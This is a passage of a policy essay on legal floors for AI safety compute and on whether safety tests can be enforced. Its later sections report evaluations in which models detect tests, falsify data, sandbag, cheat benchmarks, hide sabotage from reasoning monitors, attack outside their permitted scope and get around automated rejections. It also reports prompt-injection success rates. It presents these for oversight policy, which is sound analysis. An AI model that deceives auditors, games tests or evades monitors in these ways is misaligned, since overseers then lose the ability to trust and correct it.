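Compute growth may slow. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to go from start to product, and that investors will want to see returns before they pay for the next one. If research compute doubled once a year, the second half of the year would hold 59% of the total, and the lab would need to give safety 34% of its compute in that half after six months without safety work. With no growth it would need to give 40%. Slower growth therefore raises the share a lab must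 give to safety after postponing it, but an annual floor still allows the delay.

A company can also do capability research early, before the first window opens. The AI Futures Project lists this among the biggest weaknesses of a pause, because companies could generate training data in advance and use it later. A floor announced in January and effective from July would give a company the same chance, since data generation before July would not count toward the base.

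### Moving work between periods

A calendar window resets on a fixed date, while a rolling window always covers the most recent period, such as the latest 12 months. If the large lab repeated its pattern every year, it would pass every calendar-year test. At the end of June in the second year, however, the latest 12 months would contain one half-year at 30% and another, twice as large, at 0%, so the lab's share over a rolling window would be 10%. Rolling windows need no extra logging, because Dean and Larsen's database would already hold the time window of every job. But one bad month affects 12 successive monthly tests, so the rule has to specify whether that counts as one breach or several.

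Borrowing lets a company fall short in one period and make up the work later. An annual floor allows this within the year without requiring extra work for the delay. To remove the gain from delaying work while compute grows, a rule could require two units of safety work for every unit borrowed six months earlier. Or it could average the 12 monthly shares instead of dividing the year's safety work by the year's research compute. A company at 0% for six months and 30% for the next six would then average 15% and fail any floor above that.

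Banking lets a company carry a surplus forward. If the large lab does 300 units of safety work in a month when it owes 200, it can do 100 fewer later. This helps safety teams that occasionally need to run a very large experiment, because a company would otherwise have little reason to let them exceed the required amount. With compute doubling every six months, 100 banked units fall from 10% of a month's research compute to 5% in half a year. People who think early safety work is worth more, as it is in Gan's model, might accept a generous banking rule. But a company could save its credits and use them all in the months when it trains its most dangerous model. A limit on how many credits it can use at once would help. Banking also makes records harder to finalize. If an auditor decides in October that a project from February wasn't safety work, every later period that used those credits has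 to be recalculated.

Another option is to combine a low floor for every short period with a higher average over a longer one, such as 10% every two weeks and 20% over the year. The lab with the two-month training run could comply, because it gave safety 10% throughout the run. The lab that postponed its safety work would have to do some of it from the start.

| Rule | Least safety work from January to June | Then needed from July to December |
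|---|---|---|
| 20% of the year's total | 0% | 30% |
| 20% as the average of 12 monthly shares | 0% | 40% |
| 20% of the year's total, and at least 10% every two weeks | 10% | 25% |
| 20% of each quarter's total | 20% | 20% |

The third rule seems the best compromise. It keeps a safety team and its monitors running all year, leaves room for a big training run, and needs only one set of logs. A rolling year would also prevent a company from repeating the delay every January. Regulators elsewhere have accepted longer averages. American health insurers, for example, average their required spending on care over several years.

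### Duties tied to events

An averaging window lets a company choose the order of its work within the window. A duty tied to an event requires the company to do certain work before it starts a large training run, uses a model internally, or releases it.

Amodei's proposed risk assessments at the start of training and of internal use are duties of this kind, and Anthropic has tried something similar by postponing pretraining for its next model. In the meantime, it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Before it includes major new algorithms in training, it is also assessing whether they are safe and whether people can still monitor models that use them. A percentage floor would count that assessment the same if Anthropic did it a month after the run began.

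Event duties need different records, which show the auditor when a run was supposed to start, when it did start, and what the company had finished by then. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders never saw Anthropic's original November date and won't see the day pretraining begins. The evaluators now working inside the company might be able to confirm the dates, but they would still lack an agreed standard for when the safety work is ready. A law could require companies to file the planned date and a list of conditions with the auditor in advance.

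The definition of the event matters as much. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company that improves its models in many small steps could argue that no single step is significant. Anthropic's own trial of the idea lasts 14 days and exempts safety work. METR's tests of GPT-5 took three weeks, so a thorough outside test might not fit within the trial's 14 days.

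These waits delay dangerous capabilities less than supporters might hope. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months, on the generous assumption that it applied to every small improvement. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining gains only two or three days, because other research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent evidence.

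Slowing progress is only part of the point of a waiting period. Six weeks before a run can help a lot if the company uses them to fix the training data, even if its rivals hardly notice the delay. But a waiting period doesn't require that work, and a company could leave its safety team no larger than before. A rule could also require effort by making a company use compute equal to, say, 5% of a run's planned total on safety work before the run begins. For a run of 2,000 units, that is 100 units. However, most research compute goes to experiments rather than to the training runs behind released models, so this rule alone would leave most capability research without matching safety work. It would also do nothing about the buildup of unused algorithms that Lifland warns of.

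A continuous rule and an event rule can make up for each other's weaknesses. The forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) similarly concludes that slowing capability research would ideally combine a cap on compute, which takes effect at once, with a delay before companies use new models for research, which has longer-term benefits. The equivalent for safety work would be a floor measured over a rolling year, plus a short list of tasks due before each event.

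### Work that can't be done late

Some safety work loses most of its value after a certain date. Suppose a lab starts using a new model for its own research in March but doesn't test it for dangerous abilities until September. If the tests show that the model can break into other companies' computers, the lab can stop using it, but it can't undo anything the model did in those six months. The compute used for the tests still counts in full toward an annual floor.

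Monitoring has an even shorter deadline. The AI Futures Project distinguishes safety research that needs compute ahead of time from safety measures that need it while a model runs. To stop an agent from stealing model weights, a monitor has to check the agent's actions as they happen, because reading the logs a month later can only reveal the theft. A quarterly total is the wrong test for this work because it doesn't show when the monitors ran. A rule could instead require monitors to run whenever the agents do, and an auditor could check this by comparing the monitors' logs with the agents' logs.

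Safety research can also finish too late to affect the training run it was meant to shape. A model is pretrained, then fine-tuned, then tested before release. If the postponing lab had pretrained a model in the spring, none of its 5,190 units of safety work could have changed the pretraining data. The lab would have to save a new method for removing harmful material from the data for its next model, unless it paid to repeat pretraining. A new way to reward honesty during fine-tuning might still be ready in time.

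General research is easier to postpone. Interpretability methods developed in November can be used on every later model, and a lab that waits will have more chips and stronger research agents. This is the best argument for a long averaging window, but it assumes that the lab doesn't build anything dangerous before the research is done.

### When no good project is ready

Rigid windows can also waste compute. At a 20% floor, the large lab owes about 92 units of safety work every two weeks, at a cost of roughly $92 million. If its safety team has good uses for only half of that, the lab has to find another $46 million of safety work within days. Researchers may need a month to design a good experiment and then many chips at once to run it. A short window with no banking favors routine work that uses the same amount of compute every week.

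This objection is strong against a two-week floor of 20%, but weak against a quarterly floor or a 10% minimum that monitoring and standard tests could largely fill. The company also has a lot of control over whether projects are ready, because it decides how many safety researchers to hire. At OpenAI, according to Kahn's sources, the Superalignment team had plans and management refused the chips. If a rule excused companies that had no good project, the safety team rather than its managers should have to confirm the shortage, and the company should report the unused compute in its next disclosure. The company could then add the shortfall, plus some extra, to its next requirement or donate the compute to outside researchers.

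## Should the required share stay constant, rise or fall

Lawmakers have to decide whether the required percentage should stay constant, rise as models become more capable, or start high and then fall. A constant percentage already requires more safety work as a company's compute grows, so the choice is about what proportion of compute should go to safety.

The dispute is mostly about the takeoff period, which runs from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms the top human experts at nearly everything. Members of the AI Futures Project put the median date for its start between 2027 and 2030. The required share could therefore rise until the period starts and fall afterward.

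### The case for more effort later

The AI Futures Project argues that limiting capability research to a constant percentage of compute slows progress mostly at the wrong stage, while models are still fairly weak. Later, moving too fast is more dangerous, and an extra month is worth more because smarter AI can help with alignment and governance.

We can check the first part of this argument with Gan's model of a takeoff. In it, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, compute doubles every six months, and AI makes capability research ten times as productive by the end as at the start. Suppose the lab halves the share of compute it gives to capability research for the whole period.

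| Part of the climb in capability | Time at full speed | Time with research halved | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 15.1 months | 18.8 months | 3.7 months |
| Second half | 2.9 months | 3.3 months | 0.4 months |
| Whole takeoff | 18 months | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |

About nine tenths of the added time comes in the first half. If the lab instead halved capability research only in the second half, that half would take 4 months, and the whole takeoff would take only about a month longer than at full speed. A late cut therefore gives the lab more time with strong models and causes much less delay.

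The AI Futures Project makes this argument about limits on capability research, but it is also relevant to safety floors, because a floor that takes compute from capability research slows progress in the same lopsided way. If strong AI makes alignment research much more productive, then safety work should get its largest share when AI is strongest. The proposal for 25% by 205 ECI points rises in this way. The group's own safety floor also rises, but only because the group wants to test its publication rules while little is at stake.

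The group acknowledges that extra time at low capability might be better if rivals can easily steal a company's models or train their own on its models' answers.

### How Gan's model works

Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about safety work. His model has five parts.

1. The lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%.
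2. Danger, meaning the chance of a permanent loss of control over AI, rises with capability. Half of it builds up with each month the lab spends at a given level, and half comes with each step to a higher level, however long the step takes.
3. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, which lowers every later risk by the same proportion.
4. The regulator limits how much service customers lose. In the main case they can lose 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth.
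5. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. This deadline stands in for a rival that could overtake the lab.

The regulator then looks for the division of compute that makes a catastrophe least likely. If s is the safety share of all compute, the speed of learning relative to a lab with a 5% share is:

½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Half of the learning happens without any dedicated compute, for example when the lab studies models it has already deployed. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns. Compared with a 5% share, a 10% share produces only about a fifth more learning, and a 20% share produces half more. Each month of work removes about 8% of all later risk at a 5% share and about 10% at a 10% share.

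The inputs are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project's worked example. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance to 40%. He also assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the climb, which at full speed is the last three months. He describes the results as a conditional scenario built from risk judgments, not as estimates.

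### A high share at first

The rules below all keep capability research at 50% of compute and take the extra safety compute from what would otherwise serve customers. Customers lose the same 11.5% of services under each rule. The third column converts the shares into equivalent floors on research compute.

| Rule | Safety share of all compute | Safety share of research compute | Chance of catastrophe |
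|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 9% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 23% | 57.7% |
| One change | 25.8%, then 5% | 34%, then 9% | 52.1% |
| Twelve steps | More than a third, falling to 5% | More than 40%, falling to 9% | 51.0% |

The rule with one change lowers the share when the lab is 30% of the way up the climb, which at full speed is about month 12 of the 18. It uses slightly less total safety compute than the constant share. The twelve-step rule gains only about one more point, so a regulator who accepted the model would have little reason to write a complicated schedule. The timing doesn't have to be exact either. Gan tried ten switching points, from 5% to 90% of the way up, and the best rule at each one beat the constant share.

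A falling share reduces the chance of catastrophe by less when customers can lose more. Compared with a constant share, one that falls in twelve steps cuts that chance by 6.7 percentage points in the main case, by 4.9 points if customers can lose 34.5% of services, and by 1.2 points if they can lose 69.1%. If the initial estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the chance is lower under both policies, but the falling share still does better, with 13.8% compared with 16.3% for the constant share.

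Gan also lets the lab take compute for safety from capability research. Whether it should do so depends on how much of the compute freed from capability research when the takeoff ends could be used by customers. If they could use all of it, finishing late keeps a lot of compute from them, and in the main case nearly all the extra compute for safety should come from customers. If they could use none of it, the best constant rule cuts capability research from 50% to 40.7% of compute and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 54.8%. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, it should give some up however much customers could use. From the Form S-1, Gan infers that Anthropic may already be above 64%, though its accounts don't give an exact research share.

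When Gan's best rules do cut capability research, they mostly cut it early, which contradicts the AI Futures Project's advice on when to slow down. They do so because an early delay postpones every later level and gives safety research more time before each one. In the earlier example, halving capability research delays the second half of the climb by 3.7 months. Even with a 5% safety share, the knowledge gained in those months would lower the danger in the second half by more than a quarter, not counting the effect of spending slightly longer there.

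### Why early effort does better, and what would reverse it

Safety knowledge gained in the first month of the takeoff reduces the danger in every later month, so it is worth far more than knowledge gained in the last month, which provides almost no protection. Early safety work also takes less service away from customers. By month 18 the lab has eight times as many chips as at the start, and they run much better models, so setting aside a tenth of them for safety means losing far more service.

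This second reason relies on the baseline's odd assumption that learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount. A 10% share therefore produces as much knowledge in month one as in month 18, when it contains eight times as many chips. That may be roughly true of work limited by good ideas, but it can't be right for research that needs very large experiments.

Gan tests a variant in which the half of learning that uses compute grows with the square root of the lab's total compute. A 5% share then produces 1.5 times as much learning per month after a year and 1.9 times as much at the end. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 59.2% instead of 75%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers it to 35.2%. Compute growth is no longer a reason to do safety work early, because later safety work benefits from it as much as customers do. But early knowledge still protects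 more of the takeoff, and customers lose more when models are better, so the best safety share still falls relative to the customers' share, though more slowly.

The result could reverse if safety research gets more productive as AI improves. Gan shows that safety's share should rise relative to customers' only if that productivity grows by more than 5.5% a month and more than 3.2-fold over the whole takeoff, and even that doesn't guarantee a reversal. He tests a threefold rise, which falls just short. But he also assumes that AI makes capability research ten times as productive over the same period, and it isn't obvious why safety research should gain less. One possible reason is that safety results are harder to check, so agents may not speed up the work as much. The AI Futures Project is in effect betting that safety research will gain a lot.

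Early knowledge may also stop working. A way to catch a weak model lying might fail on a much stronger one. Gan tests a case in which half of the protection from early knowledge is gone by the end of the takeoff. On its own this doesn't reverse the result. Of the 13 versions of safety research he tries, the only one in which safety's share could rise relative to customers' combines this loss with a threefold rise in productivity. (If danger continues after the takeoff, the best share falls more slowly but doesn't start to rise.)

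Gan also counts a unit of lost service the same whenever customers lose it. He contrasts this with growth models by the economists Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people care less about extra consumption as they get richer, so a growing economy puts more of its effort into safety over time. A regulator who thinks customers will hardly miss some of their AI service by the end of the takeoff has a reason to let the safety share rise.

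A more basic doubt is whether safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. He concedes that his reading of the 40% figure makes it productive. His companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), considers a "learn-then-replay" plan, in which a lab first gives all its compute to safety research and then follows the full-speed path. By the learning formula above, two months of safety research at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%, almost as much as a constant 14.8% share achieves over 18 months. If that seems too good to be true, the other results are doubtful too. If safety research is only a quarter as productive and nothing else changes, the chance of catastrophe is 97.9% at full speed and 96.8% with a 14.5% share, so the shape of the rule hardly matters.

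### Bostrom's case for going fast first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress to come after the period when Gan would have a lab do most of its safety work. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if the aim is to give people alive today the longest and best lives. Bostrom argues that before the real system exists, researchers can only study its weaker predecessors and develop theory. Once it exists, they can probe it directly and use its abilities in their work. He therefore expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the rate before the system existed, and finally a long period of very slow progress.

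For many settings of Bostrom's model, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before full deployment. The model has no compute shares, because safety improves simply as time passes. But a floor based on his reasoning would be low while the lab builds the system and very high once the lab has it, so the required share would rise until the last stage.

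The disagreement is about when the danger arrives. Bostrom simplifies by treating the launch as a single event that either goes well or ends in disaster, so work done during the pause is in time. In Gan's model the danger builds up throughout development, and work done at the end is too late for most of it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, by OpenAI agents running on unreleased models, supports Gan's view. It was far short of a takeover, but it shows that a model can do harm outside the company before any launch.

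A late pause also requires companies to stop when they have the most to gain from continuing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two profit-seeking firms that each choose how fast to develop AI. Both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk depends on how far AI capability exceeds what safety research can handle. When the firms are equally advanced, both pause if this gap is small and both race if it is large. Faster safety research changes the gap at which they start racing, but a large enough gap still leads to a race even when safety progresses almost as fast as capability can. If real companies behave this way, voluntary restraint is most likely to hold early, before capability is far ahead of safety. A rule that leaves most of the effort until later would have to be legally binding at that stage.

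### Choosing a share before anyone knows how safety research works

Gan also asks how much a regulator loses by choosing a constant share without knowing how safety research works. In the 13 versions of his model, safety research is more or less productive, keeps or loses its value as models get stronger, and does or doesn't speed up capability research. For each version, he compares a constant share with the best one a fully informed regulator could have chosen. He looks for the share whose largest shortfall across the versions is smallest.

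In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, the chosen rule is always within 0.3 points of the informed choice, because a given safety share then costs customers the same however well the research goes, and the ranking of affordable shares barely changes. So uncertainty about productivity is a weak reason to delay setting a floor. But the result doesn't show that a constant share is best, since the test only compares constant rules with each other, and one well-timed change in the share gained 5.5 points in the main case.

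Spillover, meaning capability gains from safety work, greatly increases the regulator's loss from committing in advance. In the three versions that include it, each unit of safety compute speeds up capability research as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute would. The AI Futures Project assumes the same rate when it projects the effect of its 25% safety floor. The worst loss is then 5.9 points at the main budget, and it comes from requiring too little safety work. Spillover brings better models to customers sooner, which makes up for some of the service they lose, so an informed regulator could require a larger share. But the fixed rule has to keep the loss of service acceptable in every version, including those without spillover.

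Finding out whether safety work spills over into capabilities would eliminate the 5.9-point loss, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive would leave it unchanged. That supports having auditors estimate the capability gains from safety projects, as the AI Futures Project suggests in one of its options. A regulator who mainly wanted to slow AI down would consider faster capability progress harmful, and might respond to the same estimate by keeping the share where it was and excluding the projects with the most spillover.

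The regulator could also avoid committing to a path. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how to regulate a firm that may know more than the regulator does and may care less about harm to others. It shows that a cap on how far the firm can scale up a technology in each period, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best guarantee in the worst case. This is also the only rule of its kind that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon. The result doesn't carry over directly to a floor on safety work, because the cap limits the technology itself. But the reasoning suggests caution early on, since scaling up can't be undone in the model and holding back keeps open the option of stopping if bad news arrives.

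### Lowering the share at a milestone

A falling share would be awkward to enforce. A rising share gives a company a reason to make its models look weaker than they are. Under Gan's rule with one change, a company would instead want to reach the milestone as soon as possible, because its floor would then drop from 34% of research compute to 9%. The safety team would lose four fifths of its share of the company's chips at once, with most of the danger still ahead. Lowering the share on a fixed date would remove the reason to hurry, but a company that moved faster than expected could reach dangerous levels before the date, and one that moved slowly could have its floor cut too soon.

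Gan's model also leaves out monitoring, which companies need more of as their agents become more numerous and more capable. Many definitions of safety work would count monitoring toward the floor, and a share that fell to 9% late in the takeoff could then leave too little for either monitoring or research. A separate duty to run monitors would solve this problem.

The evidence is better for starting with a high share than for cutting it later. A low start makes sense for testing a new rule before the takeoff, but once the takeoff begins, Gan's reasons for early work are strong unless safety research soon becomes much more productive. His reasons for the later cut are mostly about preserving services for customers. By his formulas, keeping safety at 25.8% of all compute throughout the takeoff would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 45%, compared with 52.1% if the share fell to 5%, but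 customers would lose 27% of their services instead of 11.5%.

A law could set a high share from the start of the takeoff and allow a reduction only after a review. The reviewers would need to know how much a given piece of safety work lowers the risk. Gan lists this among the four measurements needed to test his predictions, along with research compute, customer use and capability progress. Counting papers or completed tests wouldn't be enough, because he defines knowledge in his model by how much risk it removes.

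## Can safety results be measured well enough to enforce

A company that fails a safety test with a billion-dollar training run at stake will challenge the test. A regulator enforcing an outcome requirement therefore needs measurements that hold up in a legal dispute, a higher standard than researchers usually apply. Current tests can often establish what a model is able to do, but they are much weaker evidence of what it won't do, which most outcome requirements depend on.

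### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. In general, n runs without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/n at the same confidence level.

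A model with a failure rate just under one in 1,000 would still fail almost 1,000 times in a million runs. The table shows what it would take to rule out rarer failures. Costs are based on $168 per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on a long hacking test, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $168 a run |
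|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $500 billion |

Any frontier company could afford the tests in the top two rows, but nobody could afford those in the bottom row, which is the standard the FAA sets per flight hour. A safety case can avoid this problem by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, as in the sandbox example. If three safeguards each fail at most once in 100 runs, testers need about 900 clean runs instead of 3 million to support a combined rate of one in a million. But testing the safeguards separately can't show that their failures are unrelated, and a model that deliberately defeats one safeguard may be able to defeat the others.

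A clean record also covers only the conditions of the test. In an experiment reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, which puts the rate below 0.015%. A company that tested only the prompt with the explanation would have reported a rate less than a tenth as high.

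Small samples often miss failures like these. Apollo ran the same task 100 times on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and Sol falsified labels in 36 runs. But 100 runs of Astra would have had an 84% chance of finding no failures.

Companies can also pass by retaking the test. Suppose a rule requires 300 clean runs. A model that fails on average once in 200 runs has a 22% chance of passing. If the company submits five slightly different versions that are no better, the chance that at least one passes is 72%. The research agents in the study by Chen and colleagues similarly resubmitted unchanged models in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Developers should therefore have to register each test before running it and report every result.

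### Models that recognize tests

The sampling formula assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. That assumption was already doubtful in September 2025, when OpenAI and Apollo published a study of scheming in frontier models. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, the models often became more aware that they were being tested, which can suppress visible scheming without changing a model's aims. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less often than the earlier o3, but in some scenarios still gave auditors falsified measurements or did badly on purpose to avoid losing capabilities.

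Newer models recognize tests more often. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests, while the European code recommends at least twenty business days. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

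Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast on AI risk at the careers organization 80,000 Hours (2026), likes the idea of making companies prove safety at set capability levels, but thinks these checkpoints depend on tests that aren't good enough yet. She also says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. That goes a little further than Apollo did, since Apollo was describing the limits of its own short evaluation.

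Discarding the runs in which the model says it suspects a test is a partial remedy. If that removes half of 3,000 clean runs, the remaining 1,500 rule out only failure rates above 0.2%. The real limit could be higher, because a model may suspect a test without saying so.

Another remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given Codex, its coding tool. It kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without approval, and 73 of Sol's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few flags the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Suspicion of a test appeared in 9.6% of Astra's turns and 2.8% of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded tasks where it appeared in either model's turn,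 Astra still had 57% fewer flags.

A regulator could reasonably require this kind of simulation because it starts from real work. However, OpenAI considers the results more useful for judging risk inside the company than for judging safety among customers, who use the model differently. Neither model was flagged for behavior that was part of a broader misaligned plan, but zero in 54,218 only rules out rates above about one in 18,000.

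### When a model's reasoning reveals less

OpenAI identified misbehavior in the simulation by judging each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's. OpenAI found that it tends to be shorter and often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI told models to follow a rule in their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length samples, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

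So Astra may have received fewer flags partly because it left fewer clues. Tests that score actions rather than reasoning provide some reassurance. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier but forbidden target. At the maximum reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a statement to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

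OpenAI also tested how well Astra could hide sabotage when told to. When monitors saw only the models' reasoning, Astra evaded them more often than Sol did. A sensitive monitor built for the test also saw the model's actions and caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI's ordinary monitoring sometimes failed to give such cases the top priority, which alerts its security team. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests that push the model to evade monitors. The company promises not to accept further losses beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned. That is a kind of outcome requirement, but the system card doesn't specify the limit.

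In June, METR (2026) found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so visible, because a company that catches overt misbehavior would probably also catch something worse. It warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra misbehaves less than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests, recognizes tests more often and reveals less in its reasoning. This pattern is consistent with METR's worry, but also with Astra being both better aligned and more capable. A ceiling on observed misbehavior would reward the company in either case.

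### Three time horizons for one model

METR also couldn't settle on a score for GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, because the result depended on how it counted cheating attempts. It was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, on its standard set of software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

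| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above a 40-hour limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range | Yes |

If a law required a safety case for any model above a hypothetical limit of 40 hours, Sol would need one under two of the scoring rules but not under METR's usual one, even though the model is the same. This would be true of any limit between about 12 and 70 hours. For limits between about 70 and 270 hours, Sol would need a safety case only if cheating counted as success.

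Each scoring rule has a flaw as a legal test. Counting cheating as failure rewards the developer of a model that cheats a lot, because the model looks weaker and the developer faces lighter duties. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did, although a regulator might care that it could find the hidden answers. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. A law could choose one rule in advance and separately limit the cheating rate, so that a company couldn't benefit from a model that cheats.

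The ordinary uncertainty would remain. The interval under METR's usual rule runs from 5 to 40 hours, or three doublings. That covers 21 months of progress at the seven-month doubling time that Fist and colleagues cite for software development.

METR considers none of its three numbers robust. It still judged that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-run trend suggested that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models. That is a sensible expert judgment, but a company could easily dispute it in court. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that rested on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but it doesn't want the public to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

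Other testers have the same problem. The Decoder reports that all five models in a UK AISI study of hacking tests tried to cheat, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). The rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.4% and 12.6%. If UK AISI ran each model about as many times, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. METR says the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

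### What tests can establish

A test is most convincing when a model succeeds at something dangerous. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

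If a model succeeds in 12 out of 12 attempts, we can be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 78% of the time. At the median price, those runs cost about $2,000. A rule triggered by "can break into this network" would be fairly easy to apply to a model that succeeds. A model that fails might succeed with more time or better tools, and UK AISI has found that raising the compute cap on a test changes the measured ability. So the rule would have to set a testing budget, and the regulator would need a steady supply of new tests.

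A company could still dispute what success on the test shows. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI intended, as Help Net Security notes. UK AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. These objections matter less if, under the rule, success only triggers further duties, such as stronger security, and isn't treated as proof that the model could break into a real company.

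Comparisons between models are the next most useful results, because some flaws in a test affect every model alike. In the UK AISI simulations described earlier, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A difference that large is unlikely to be noise and would justify a closer investigation.

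This evaluation would be harder to turn into a legal limit. OpenAI's system card reports 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, for what appears to be an earlier version. When UK AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the count fell to 2 of 500. A 5% limit would block or clear Astra depending on how explicitly the prompt ruled out internet use. Testers also have to decide how permission affects the score. Astra often asked for it, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and sometimes took that as approval.

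Comparisons can also conflict. UK AISI found that Astra was more likely than Sol to attack outside its permitted scope, while OpenAI found the opposite with its planted target. Both results can be right, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to attack. But if a rule required a new model to be no worse than its predecessor, whether the model passed would depend on who chose the test. Astra also often suspected that UK AISI's environment was simulated. If it attacked only for that reason, the comparison overstates the danger.

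Safeguard tests produce clear outcomes, since an attack either works or it doesn't. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% against Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of similar attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attempts. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 3% chance of at least one success in 15 tries and an 88% chance in 1,000, so a rule has to specify the number of attempts.

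Researchers can also measure narrow, known kinds of misbehavior, such as the ten that Chen and colleagues' agents worked on. A regulator could require proof that a failure has become rarer, but only if someone has already identified that failure. UK AISI calls spotting new failures an urgent and open technical question.

Writing tests after training can make this evidence stronger. OpenAI built two of its evaluations after Astra had finished training, so it couldn't have trained the model on them. In one, an automated reviewer had just rejected an action. Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, which used warnings such as denied access, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A regulator could likewise write new tests for each model and keep them secret until training ends.

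### Counting incidents

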